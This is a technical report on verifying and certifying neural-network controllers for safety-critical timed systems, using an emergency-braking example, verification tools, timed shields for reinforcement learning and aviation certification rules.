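An implementation J robustly satisfies a specification if a perturbed version, J_Δ, refines that specification, where Δ is the largest permitted error. J_Δ has wider output guards and later invariants than J, so an output may come up to Δ too early or too late. Its input guards are narrower by Δ at each end, because a component with an inexact clock can't reliably tell whether an input close to the limit came in time.

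Suppose the controller's network always finishes within 35 ms, and a timer holds the command until 40 ms after the detection. The model J then responds after exactly 40 ms. With Δ = 3 ms, J_Δ responds after 37 to 43 ms, so it still refines the 55 ms limit. This refinement holds for any Δ up to 15 ms.

Specifications remain exact in this theory, so the definitions of refinement, composition and the quotient don't change. Larsen and colleagues prove that if two implementations robustly satisfy their specifications, their composition robustly satisfies the composition of the specifications. The quotient's theorem also carries over, so S ∥ J_Δ ≤ T exactly when J_Δ ≤ T\S. Only the missing component is inexact here, so the ranges in S must already include the timing errors of the detector and the brake unit.

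The robust theory also identifies specifications that only a perfect machine could implement. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that must serve within 6 time units of the customer's choice of drink, but can accept the coin as late as time 6, which leaves no time to make the coffee. The braking system would have the same fault with a limit of 45 ms, because the slowest detection would leave the controller no time. The ordinary consistency check accepts this specification, while the robust check rejects it for every Δ above zero.

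Calculating the largest Δ a specification can tolerate takes much longer as components are added. For the ring of nodes that pass a token, the group's prototype needed about 1 second for one node, 11 seconds for two, 2 minutes for three and almost 18 minutes for four. The composition theorem helps because it lets engineers choose one Δ and check each implementation separately, although they still have to check that the specifications are compatible at that Δ. The method can also err on the safe side by rejecting a specification that has a robust implementation.

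Clock error is usually tiny on this scale. A timer that is wrong by 0.01% is off by 5.5 microseconds after 55 ms. The average run on Swami's CPU slowed by almost 90 ms under the combined load, and Δ would have to be larger than the controller's entire time limit to cover a delay like that.

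## Showing that an on-time command is also a right one

A controller that always answers within 55 ms can still request a deceleration outside its limits of 6 and 8 m/s². To rule this out, engineers have to calculate which values the network can produce, and then what those values do to the car.

### Bounding what a network can output

Even a single sensor reading has infinitely many possible values, so verification tools take a whole range of inputs at once and calculate limits that contain every possible output.

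Suppose a tiny invented network receives one sensor reading x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and requests a deceleration of

f = 6.5 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The request is therefore always between 6.5 and 7.5. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. Each ReLU gives a value from 0 to 1, so the method concludes that f lies between 6.5 and 8.5, and the network seems to break the limit of 8. This range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, when both depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

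*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids much of this loss by using straight lines as bounds. If a ReLU's input z ranges from ℓ to u, with ℓ < 0 < u, its output lies on or below the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). For the two ReLUs here, the lines are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. When the tool adds them, x cancels and the upper limit for f is 7.5, which is exact.

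Results are rarely exact for larger networks. The line lies above the true ReLU by up to 0.5 in this example, and such gaps add up over all the neurons whose input could have either sign. If the limits are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the tool splits the input range and tries again on each part. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are straight lines, so the gap disappears. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, but halving the range of each of ten inputs already produces 1,024 parts. The tool also searches for inputs that violate the requirement. If it runs out of time, it reports "unknown".

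### Following the network around the loop

A command changes the car's speed and position, and these determine the network's next input. To verify the whole loop, a tool starts with a range of states, bounds the commands the network could give in them, uses the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats. If none of these ranges contains a collision, the car is safe for the period covered.

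Each step of the analysis starts from a range that already includes some states the car can't reach, so the overestimate can grow with every step. Suppose a car is at most 1 m from the centre of its lane, and its controller halves the distance in every step. An analysis that bounds the position and the correction separately allows any correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, whatever the position, so its bound after one step is 1.5 m. After ten steps the bound is about 58 m, although the real car is within a millimetre of the centre. Better tools analyse the network and the physics together, which preserves the link between position and correction within a step. They still lose information whenever they replace the exact set of reachable states with a simple shape such as a box.

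According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, guarantees from such tools rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. That is too few for a controller that steers all day, but it could be enough for an emergency stop. Braking from 100 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds, or 85 steps of 55 ms.

Shorter steps also mean more of them. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s, with a network that estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated from which cells the aircraft would certainly stay on the runway:

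| Commands per second | Cells verified as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous control | 84% |

The analysis gave the fast controller 0% because it added up a hundred small errors per second instead of one. The 0% is not evidence that the controller was dangerous, since more frequent commands usually improve steering.

For continuous control, the researchers replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which let a standard tool follow the motion without separate control steps. The verified share of 84% is valid only if every margin is wide enough to contain the network's real output. The network solvers could not settle this for about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour limit for one of them. In a few of the other cells, the network exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the verified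 share to 83%, but most of the checks remained unsettled.

### Proofs that hold for any number of steps

Two methods from 2026 avoid this accumulation of errors, although neither has been tried on the taxiing aircraft. One uses Vehicle, a language in which engineers write down a property of a network once. Vehicle then helps train the network to have that property, sends it to a network solver for checking, and exports it to a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof has two parts:

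ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies that the system with f is safe.

Here N is the network and ψ is the property. The theorem prover handles the second part and uses no other information about the network. As with the quotient, engineers derive a requirement on one component from a requirement on the whole system.

The simplest example is a car in a crosswind. In each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. If s is the current sensor reading and r the previous one, an ideal controller would change the car's sideways velocity by r − 2s. The property ψ allows the network to deviate from this by less than 1.25, as long as both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The equations of motion then reduce the car's next distance from the centre of the road to three contributions:

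- the latest change in the wind, at most 1;
- the errors in the two readings, at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75;
- the network's deviation, less than 1.25.

The car is therefore always less than 3 units from the centre, and its next reading is less than 3.25, within the range for which the solver checked the network. The same argument applies to every later step, so the error never grows.

The medical device mentioned at the start of this report is a harder case, because the drug concentration changes continuously between doses. Its network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five measurements and has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The property requires that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose stays within a safe limit. This is sufficient only if doses are at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to reach its peak. The proof about values therefore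 depends on a proof about timing, and a timed specification can express the minimum interval as a guard.

The model of the patient is crude, since it represents the body as a single container of blood. The proof also depends on Vehicle and the network solver being correct, because the theorem prover doesn't check their results.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) prove a different property, contraction, for a small four-rotor drone. A system is contracting if any two of its paths move closer together over time, so a disturbed drone returns to its planned course. Contraction at a given state depends on the rates of change there, so a tool can check a whole region of states at once without following the drone through time.

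The check also uses ranges, so it too can treat repeats of a variable as if they were independent. The researchers show the effect with two equivalent forms of one expression, which must never be positive for their proof of contraction to work. One form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive, and the other gives −5 to 0, which is sufficient. They included the check in training by using the second form and a theorem that reduces the number of extreme cases from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024.

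The drone's state consists of ten numbers, and its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training the controller and the measure of distance used in the proof took about 11 minutes. The certified region extends 10 m in each direction from its centre and includes speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis. The proof doesn't guarantee that the drone stays inside this region, and in some simulated flights it left and then returned. The method doesn't limit the size of the commands either, so they could exceed what the motors can deliver.

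### When the information is already old

The drone's certificate also assumes that the controller responds instantly. In the braking system, a command may be based on an observation that is 55 ms old. At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.5 m in that time.

Suppose each detection includes the distance to the obstacle at that moment, and the controller receives a value of 65 m. It requests 7 m/s², and the brake unit delivers at least 6. From 100 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 64.3 m to stop, so the request seems just enough. But the car covers 1.5 m while the network calculates and another 0.4 m while the brake unit responds. That leaves only 63.1 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h. Every component has met its deadline, and the request was within the permitted range. If the distance comes from a camera image that the detector took 30 ms to process, the car has moved a further 0.8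 m during that time.

A controller can correct for this by calculating where the car will be when the command takes effect, but it needs to know the delay. If the response time varies from 10 to 55 ms, that position is uncertain by 1.25 m. When braking, the controller can safely assume the longest delay, but when steering around a bend, turning too early or too late can be dangerous. The timer from the previous section, which holds every command until a fixed moment, makes the average response slower but the correction more accurate.

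*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) includes the delay in its model of the loop. The controller reads the state at the start of each period, and its command takes effect at the start of the next one and lasts until that period ends. The model is easy to combine with a worst-case execution time because the only hardware information it requires is that the network's computation takes less than a period. With a period of 55 ms, though, a command remains in force until its observation is 110 ms old, by which time a car at 100 km/h has moved 3.1 m.

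The effect is far larger in their own example, a collision avoidance system for drones with a period of one second. The two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they approach head-on, they get 1,300 feet closer before a new command takes effect, and the model counts any separation under 500 feet as a collision.

### Certificates that cover every delay

For some systems, the exact delay doesn't matter. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, consider systems whose quantities can never become negative, such as the amounts of liquid in connected tanks. The state x changes according to

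x′(t) = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ)),

where τ is a constant delay, Φ is the network, y = Cx is what it observes, and B and C have no negative entries. The researchers first find two numbers such that the network's output always lies between γ₁y and γ₂y. The system then returns to its resting state for every τ if two conditions hold:

- A₀ has no negative entries off its diagonal, and A₁ + Bγ₁C has none at all. This keeps the quantities from becoming negative.
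- A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C is stable, so that disturbances would die out if there were no delay.

Neither condition contains τ. In the example with three quantities, every entry of A₁ is 3 and the network's output lies between −3y and −2.44y, so the entries of A₁ + Bγ₁C are 0 and the first condition just holds. For the second condition, each row of A₀ adds up to −5, and the delayed terms add 3 × (3 − 2.44) = 1.68. The total is −3.32, and a negative total is enough for stability in a matrix of this kind. Without the network, the total would be +4 and the system would be unstable.

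In simulations, the system settled even with a delay of 16 seconds. For comparison, Montazeri and Siami adapted an established method, which has to repeat its calculation for each delay. It was up to 100,000 times slower and failed to certify some cases. But the new certificate applies only to linear systems of this special type, starting points near the resting state and constant delays.

No certificate for emergency braking can hold for every possible delay. Whatever the controller requests, the car will hit the obstacle if the command arrives late enough. Any proof for the braking system therefore needs a bound on the delay from the timing analysis.

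### Images that nobody can specify

All these proofs describe the network's inputs with a few numbers, such as a distance or a drug concentration. A camera image is much harder to describe. The detector's specification requires "detection" within 20 to 30 ms of "obstacle", but the detector receives pixels, and nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels show an obstacle.

Clavière and colleagues point out that a network's expected behaviour is usually specified by example data, which cover only individual points. Engineers can extend each point a little by proving that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer, but this leaves out almost all the inputs between the examples. For instance, a proof about small changes to an image of a child in sunlight wouldn't cover an image of a child in a raincoat at dusk, because the two images differ too much.

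ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues addressed the problem for the taxiing aircraft by replacing the camera with a second network. Earlier researchers had trained this network on images of the runway. It generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variations in the surroundings. Joining the two networks produces a single network with only a few inputs, and ordinary tools can bound its output.

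To make this manageable, the earlier researchers had reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. Even then, the proof covers only the images that the stand-in can produce. It doesn't cover a wet runway reflecting the sun, for example, unless the stand-in can generate one, and there is no mathematical test of whether the stand-in has left out something that matters.

This limits what an interface for the detector can guarantee. Engineers can specify "whenever an obstacle is present, report it within 30 ms", and the composition theorem applies to it. But they can't prove that a detector meets this specification, because it describes the road and the detector's inputs are pixels. They could restrict the assumption to certain conditions, such as daylight and dry roads, but those also have to be recognised from the same camera. Separating the detector from the controller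 makes the controller's inputs simple enough for a proof, but the evidence for the detector still has to come from tests.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A network satisfies input-enabledness, the requirement that a component respond to every input, because it always produces an output. But training gives no reason to expect a sensible output when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

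When a network has few inputs, engineers can use the interface to state the range of inputs that the proof covers. The solver checked the medical network for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C. The proof does not cover a patient who weighs 120 kg, but the device can detect this with a simple comparison before the network chooses a dose, and call a doctor instead. In contract terms, the range is an assumption that the device can check while running.

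Checking each input separately doesn't work for images, because every pixel of a strange image may have an ordinary brightness and only the combination is strange. Engineers can train another network to recognise unfamiliar images, but that network is also trained on examples, so it can miss the images that nobody thought of. Such a monitor may well reduce the number of failures, but it doesn't supply the missing assumption in a proof.

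The controller's own behaviour can also produce unfamiliar inputs. Recordings of good drivers contain few images from a car drifting off the road. If a network trained on them gives one poor command, the next image may be less familiar than the last, which makes another poor command more likely. A test on recorded images would not reveal this problem, but a proof about the whole loop would rule it out for the states it covers.

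### Networks with a list of their own mistakes

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, engineers can try them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. For each system, an existing table gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of situations. Tables for the real systems they are modelled on need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has only 512 MB.

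A Safety Net compresses the table. Engineers train networks to reproduce it, then run every grid point through them and store each point the networks get wrong, along with the correct advice, in a smaller table of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it among the exceptions. It uses a network's answer only if the point isn't there.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
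|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point, even where the network is wrong. A worse network makes the exceptions table longer but doesn't make the system less safe. The percentages correspond to about 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. The training data contain every point on the grid, so unfamiliar inputs can't occur. Because the networks don't need to generalise, Christensen and colleagues train them to memorise the data.

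The answers also come quickly, in an average of 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS on a workstation's processor, while the real systems update their advice once per second. A worst-case time would have to include the slowest search of the exceptions on the aircraft's own computer.

The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the situations between them. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, an average of 9 degrees apart, and rounding can move a situation across the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right". An earlier version of Safety Nets checked whole boxes of situations instead of single points, but only for a much smaller part of the problem.

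HCAS also simplifies the real horizontal system, for example by assuming that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the real system's full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. Each extra input multiplies the number of points, which rules out images. The method also requires an existing table of correct answers, so it can't help with tasks that engineers use learning for because they don't know the right answers.

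The braking controller might be simple enough to use a lookup table instead of a network. If it receives only a distance of up to 100 m and a speed of up to 50 m/s, both in steps of 0.5, there are 20,301 combinations. Engineers could calculate a safe braking request for each one, with the delay included, and round distances down and speeds up so that rounding errors lead to harder braking. A table of that size fits on almost any processor.

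## Timed shields: guarantees that do not depend on knowing the policy

Most tasks that need a learned controller are too complicated for a lookup table, and a proof about a network no longer applies after retraining. Engineers can avoid proving anything about the network by adding a shield, a small program with no learned parts. The shield sits between the network and the brake unit and corrects any output that would break the specification.

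Let C be the controller's specification. The certification argument so far needed X ≤ C for one particular controller X. A shield Sh has to satisfy

X ∥ Sh ≤ C for every controller X.

This is possible because only the shield's outputs reach the brake unit. Composition preserves refinement, so the car then brakes before the deadline whatever network is behind the shield, even one that freezes or sends random commands. The engineers therefore don't need to model the network or redo the proof after it is retrained.

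*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning in systems where time advances in steps. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extended shields to deadlines in continuous time, using the timed I/O automata of the Aalborg theory.

### Correcting outputs or restricting choices

A post-shield comes after the controller and replaces its outputs where necessary. Bloem and colleagues require two properties of it:

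- Correctness: whatever the controller does, the controller and the shield together refine the specification.
- No unnecessary deviation: the shield passes on the controller's outputs unchanged as long as they are correct and the controller never waits until the last permitted moment.

Without the second property, a shield could ignore the network and always send its own command.

A pre-shield comes before the controller and gives it a list of the actions that are safe at that moment. The list must contain every safe action and no unsafe one. For the braking controller, the list after a detection would be "command" and "wait", and at the deadline only "command" would remain. But if the network is still calculating at the deadline, the pre-shield can't send the command itself. As Bloem and colleagues point out, it needs a controller that chooses from the list. So if nobody has bounded the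 network's response time, a hard deadline calls for a post-shield.

### Building a post-shield

The construction starts from the specification and has five parts:

1. A monitor observes the controller. It is a copy of the specification in which every output has become an input, and it enters an error location when it observes an output or a delay that the specification forbids. A controller refines a deterministic specification exactly when it can never bring the monitor into this location.
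2. A second copy of the monitor observes the shield. Its actions carry a prime, so command is what the network sends to the shield, and command′ is what the shield sends to the brake unit.
3. A control automaton determines when the shield may send which primed output.
4. The three automata together form a game. The shield chooses the primed outputs, and its opponent chooses everything else, including what the network does. The shield loses if the primed monitor reaches its error location.
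5. The program Uppaal Tiga solves the game, much as Ecdar solves a consistency game, and returns a winning strategy. The three automata, restricted by this strategy, are the shield.

The proof covers every network because the opponent in the game can make any move a network could make.

The control automaton ensures that the shield doesn't interfere without reason. It permits three kinds of action:

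| Situation | What the shield may send |
|---|---|
| The controller has made no error | a copy of the controller's output |
| The controller has made an error | any output, at any time |
| Any further delay would make a violation unavoidable | any output that the specification allows at that moment |

Bloem and colleagues call the action in the last row a last-chance action. Without it, the shield could respond to a late controller only after the deadline had passed. However, the shield may override a controller that was about to answer at the last moment, since nobody can tell whether it would have.

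### The last chance to brake in time

The quotient showed that a command must reach the brake unit within 85 ms of the obstacle appearing. Outputs take no time in a timed automaton, so the shield in the model could wait until exactly 85 ms. Suppose the real shield needs up to 2 ms to issue a command. It must then start at 85 − 2 = 83 ms at the latest:

| Time since the obstacle appeared | Event in the worst case |
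|---|---|
| 30 ms | the detector reports the obstacle |
| 83 ms | the network has sent nothing, so the shield starts to issue the fallback command |
| 85 ms | the command reaches the brake unit |
| 100 ms | the car brakes |

The network's commands pass through the shield, so they too must arrive by 83 ms. A network that answers after 84 ms would be in time without the shield, but with it the car brakes on the fallback command. The shield must then discard the late command, because the specification allows only one command per detection.

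The 83 ms limit also applies only if the shield receives "obstacle" directly. A shield that receives only unmarked detections has to allow for the slowest one, so it must start 53 ms after the detection.

The fallback command could be a fixed request for 7 m/s², the middle of the permitted range from 6 to 8. A timed automaton can't represent this number, but a few lines of ordinary code can check the network's requests against the two limits and reduce a request for 9 to 8.

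With the shield in place, the network's deadline becomes soft, although the car's is still hard. If the network runs on a graphics processor and is late once in a thousand times, the car brakes on the fallback command that one time. Nobody has to find the network's worst-case execution time, which may be impossible on such hardware.

### Handing control back

After an error, the shield may send any command the specification allows, and the basic construction doesn't guarantee that the network ever regains control. A single error could leave the car with fixed-force braking for the rest of the journey.

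The shield can't observe the network's internal state. Suppose the network sends a command although no detection has arrived. It may still be idle, or it may be behaving as if a detection had just come in, in which case another stray command will follow within 55 ms. Bloem and colleagues represent each possibility by a fault model, two copies of the specification joined by a single error. The shield runs all the fault models alongside the network and discards any that the network's behaviour contradicts. In this example, a second stray command would rule out the idle model, and 55 ms of silence would rule out the other. The shield returns control once all the remaining models have the same location and clock readings as its own monitor.

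The game can also require recovery within a fixed time. Either guarantee holds only if the network makes a single, temporary error and one of the fault models covers it. Safety doesn't depend on this assumption, so a network with an unforeseen fault may lose control permanently but can't make the car miss its deadline. For some specifications, no recovery guarantee is possible. For example, if a fault changes a clock that the system never resets, the models can never match again. The number of models needed to cover every fault of a given type can also grow exponentially.

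An ordinary feedforward network largely avoids the problem because it has no memory. Once it has finished its current calculation, its next output depends only on its next input.

### A platoon of cars

Bloem and colleagues tested post-shields on a simulated platoon. The leading car accelerates and brakes at random, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning drives the cars behind it. At every time unit the controller sets each of these cars' acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s², up to a speed of 20 m/s. It earns more reward when the cars drive closer together, but is penalised if a gap shrinks to 5 m or exceeds 200 m. Each run lasts 2,000 time units or until a crash.

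| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield during and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The paper gives the number of runs per controller as both 1,000 and 10,000, but only 1,000 fits the other figures. With ten cars and no shield, 983 runs crashed and the average run lasted 544 time units. If there had been 10,000 runs, the rest would have lasted the full 2,000 units, and the average would have been above 1,800.

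None of the shielded controllers crashed. With six cars, the unshielded controller did not crash either, but 1,000 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of about three in a thousand. A shield is therefore worth having even when tests go well.

Training with the shield gave a lower reward in every row than adding the shield after training. This is surprising because earlier work had found that removing unsafe actions can speed up learning. Bloem and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to explain the result. The experiment tests the shield only against wrong outputs, since the controller chooses an acceleration at every time unit and is never late.

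The shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a policy may learn to propose unsafe actions if it receives the reward for the safe actions that replace them. Punishing such proposals makes them rarer, but the final policy may still make some.

### Obstacles that appear along the way

The shields described so far enforce a specification that engineers fixed in advance. A robot in an unknown building discovers new obstacles as it moves, so it needs a different shield at almost every step. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area the robot can see into a grid of at least 20 by 20 cells. They compute one shield per cell in advance, each for an obstacle in that cell alone, because covering every arrangement of obstacles would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Computing the per-cell shields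 takes from about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid.

At each step, a program combines the shields for the occupied cells and permits only the commands that all of them permit. In some positions this leaves no command, for instance when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program treats those positions as unsafe too and repeats the calculation until every remaining position has a permitted command.

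An obstacle could still be just outside the robot's view. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, so the robot always has a way to stay inside the area it has seen. If no shield for the new view covers the robot's position, the robot keeps using the old shield. This guarantees safety as long as the obstacles don't move, but in some simulations the robot got stuck.

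### One shield for each car

The game solved to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks, which makes a single shield for many vehicles impractical. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) instead computes a separate shield for each car in a similar platoon. The first attempt failed because no shield can protect a car from being hit from behind, and in the model a damaged car can no longer keep its distance from the car in front.

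The researchers solved this with assumptions and guarantees. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, without assuming anything about the other cars. The next car's shield may rely on that guarantee and adds its own, and so on to the front. For three cars and gaps of up to 50 m, computing the shields this way took 3 seconds, while computing a single shield for the whole platoon took 78 minutes. With gaps of up to 200 m, the researchers stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. Computing a shield for one car at that range took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for every car in a platoon of ten. Engineers still have to find suitable guarantees themselves.

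### A learned scheduler with a timetable in reserve

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to scheduling on a chip with six neural-network processors. Some networks have hard deadlines and run at regular intervals, while requests with soft deadlines arrive unpredictably. Before the system starts, a program computes a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline even if every layer takes its worst-case time. Every 5 ms, a learned policy proposes a different schedule that also fits in soft requests. The system runs the proposed schedule only if it passes a check, and otherwise runs the reference schedule.

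The check compares the two schedules at a moment when neither has a layer with a hard deadline in progress. This moment, called the cut, can differ from one processor to another. The proposal has to satisfy four conditions:

- It is a valid schedule: no processor runs two layers at once, and no layer starts before the layers it depends on have finished.
- Every network with a hard deadline that finishes before the cut finishes on time.
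- It completes every hard-deadline layer that the reference schedule would have completed by the cut.
- It completes each such layer before the reference schedule needs the result.

If all four conditions hold, the system can return to the reference schedule after the cut, skip any work already done, and still meet every hard deadline. The proof does not depend on how the policy works.

The check may reject a safe proposal because an exact test would be too slow. Comparing the remaining work with the available time would be quick but unsound. Blanco and colleagues give the example of three jobs of 6 time units each and two processors with 10 units each. The total work is 18 units and the total capacity is 20, but one processor would have to run two of the jobs, which takes 12 units.

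With the check switched off, the policy met 99.8% of the hard deadlines. With the check on, it met all of them. However, the theorem assumes true worst-case times, while the experiment used profiled times, which may not include the slowest case.

### What engineers still have to know

Shields remove the need to know the policy, but they need a correct model of everything else. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank with an inflow of at most 2 litres per second and a valve that must stay open for at least 3 seconds once opened. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. They construct the shield by solving a game, which the shield wins as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, so its behaviour after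 that is unrestricted.

The platoon has the same weakness. The leading car never brakes harder than 2 m/s² in the model, so it needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. A real car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 25 m, and no shield designed for the model would always leave enough room for that. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the need for exact knowledge by letting an adversary choose the surroundings' behaviour from a given set. The policy must comply with its shield under every adversary, but the true behaviour still has to lie within that set.

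A shield also needs a fallback that is safe in every state where it might have to take over. Braking is a convenient fallback for a controller that only brakes, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that loses its steering network in a bend needs more than a fixed command. Solving the game shows whether a safe fallback exists in the model. The braking system, for example, would have no shield under the 40 ms limit from the section on the quotient, because no controller could meet that limit.

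Sensing is a bigger gap for the braking system. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a shield that receives only detections never starts its clock, and the car drives on even though neither the network nor the shield has broken its specification. A separate sensor such as a radar could start the clock, but the guarantee would then depend on that sensor.

Finally, the shield itself must meet its deadlines. The dynamic shield of Corsi and colleagues was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch, but it still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on a personal computer. Their robot needs a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the slowest steps would miss the deadline by a wide margin. Blanco and colleagues avoid this by considering at most 64 layers at a time and including the scheduler's own running time in the schedule. The learned policy takes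 about 0.04 ms of every 5 ms. Shields computed in advance can be faster still. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that produces compact shields as decision trees, whose depth limits the number of comparisons per decision.

Even a fast shield can be late if the network slows it down. A shield that normally takes 2 ms might take 10 ms if it shares a processor or memory with a large network, and a faulty network could flood it with commands. The assumption that components affect each other only through their declared actions therefore matters more with a shield than without one. The safest arrangement is to run the shield on a separate small chip that reads the network's latest command at fixed intervals, however many commands the network sends.

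### When caution cancels the benefit of learning

A shield has to guard against everything its model allows, however unlikely, so it may forbid the behaviour that made learning worthwhile. The platoon results seem to support this objection. With four cars, the shield reduced the average reward from 1,070 to 685. Brorholt and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between ten cars, where lower is better. Their best unshielded policy scored 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded one.

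In both experiments, the unshielded cars did better by driving so close together that a sudden stop ahead could cause a crash. A hard safety requirement rules this out with or without a shield, so the lost reward isn't a fair measure of excessive caution. In the ten-car experiment, most unshielded policies were also much worse than the best one and varied widely between training runs, while the shielded policies converged quickly to similar results. In a second test, on a simulated chemical plant, the best shielded policy had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded one.

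The objection is stronger when a shield forbids safe actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a simple case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent chooses, it has to forbid 1, even if the best outcome is for one particular agent to choose 1. In three of the paper's six test environments, independent shields could not meet the safety requirement. In one of these, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through them to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. The researchers had to give the runner a cautious shield that never let it enter a doorway, because the others might let go.

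Their remedy is to let the agents rely on each other's guarantees, for example that one agent will hold a door until another reaches the goal. Before training, a program checks that the shields can enforce all the guarantees in a set at once. Unlike in the platoon, the guarantees may depend on each other in a circle. The learning process then chooses among the approved sets according to the reward they bring. Where independent shields existed, this raised the reward close to that of a team under central control. In the largest environments, the search examined up to 12,001 sets and approved at most 390, and the best safe behaviour may need a set that the search never tries.

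The guarantee barely affected the learned scheduler's performance. Under heavy load, the policy met about 81.4% of the soft deadlines both with and without the check, while the best competing method met 59.5% with its hard deadlines protected. Training had penalised missed hard deadlines heavily, so the policy rarely proposed a schedule that the check rejected.

How much a shielded braking controller gains from learning would likewise depend on how often the network produces a command in time. A driving model that takes 99 ms, as Alpamayo-R1 does, would miss the shield's 53 ms limit after every detection, so the car would always brake on the fallback command, still within 100 ms of the obstacle appearing.

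## What certification requires and where a refinement proof would fit

Even if a manufacturer is certain that its controller meets every deadline, it may still have to convince an authority. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for this, so its rules are a good guide to what kind of evidence a timing proof would count as.

### From a safety requirement to a line of code

Certification starts with a requirement on the whole aircraft. Clavière and colleagues give a typical example, that the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. Engineers divide this into requirements on each system and then on each item of software or hardware, and record which higher requirement each one serves. They must provide evidence that every item meets its requirements, and argue that the items together meet the original requirement.

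Certification requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation has five Design Assurance Levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. An aircraft controller as critical as the one in the braking system would probably be at level A or B.

The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, extends this chain down to the code. Engineers write tests for each requirement and, at levels A to C, measure which parts of the code the tests have reached. Suppose a hand-written braking program has a branch for speeds above 130 km/h that no test enters. A reviewer can find out whether a test is missing or the branch does something that no requirement covers.

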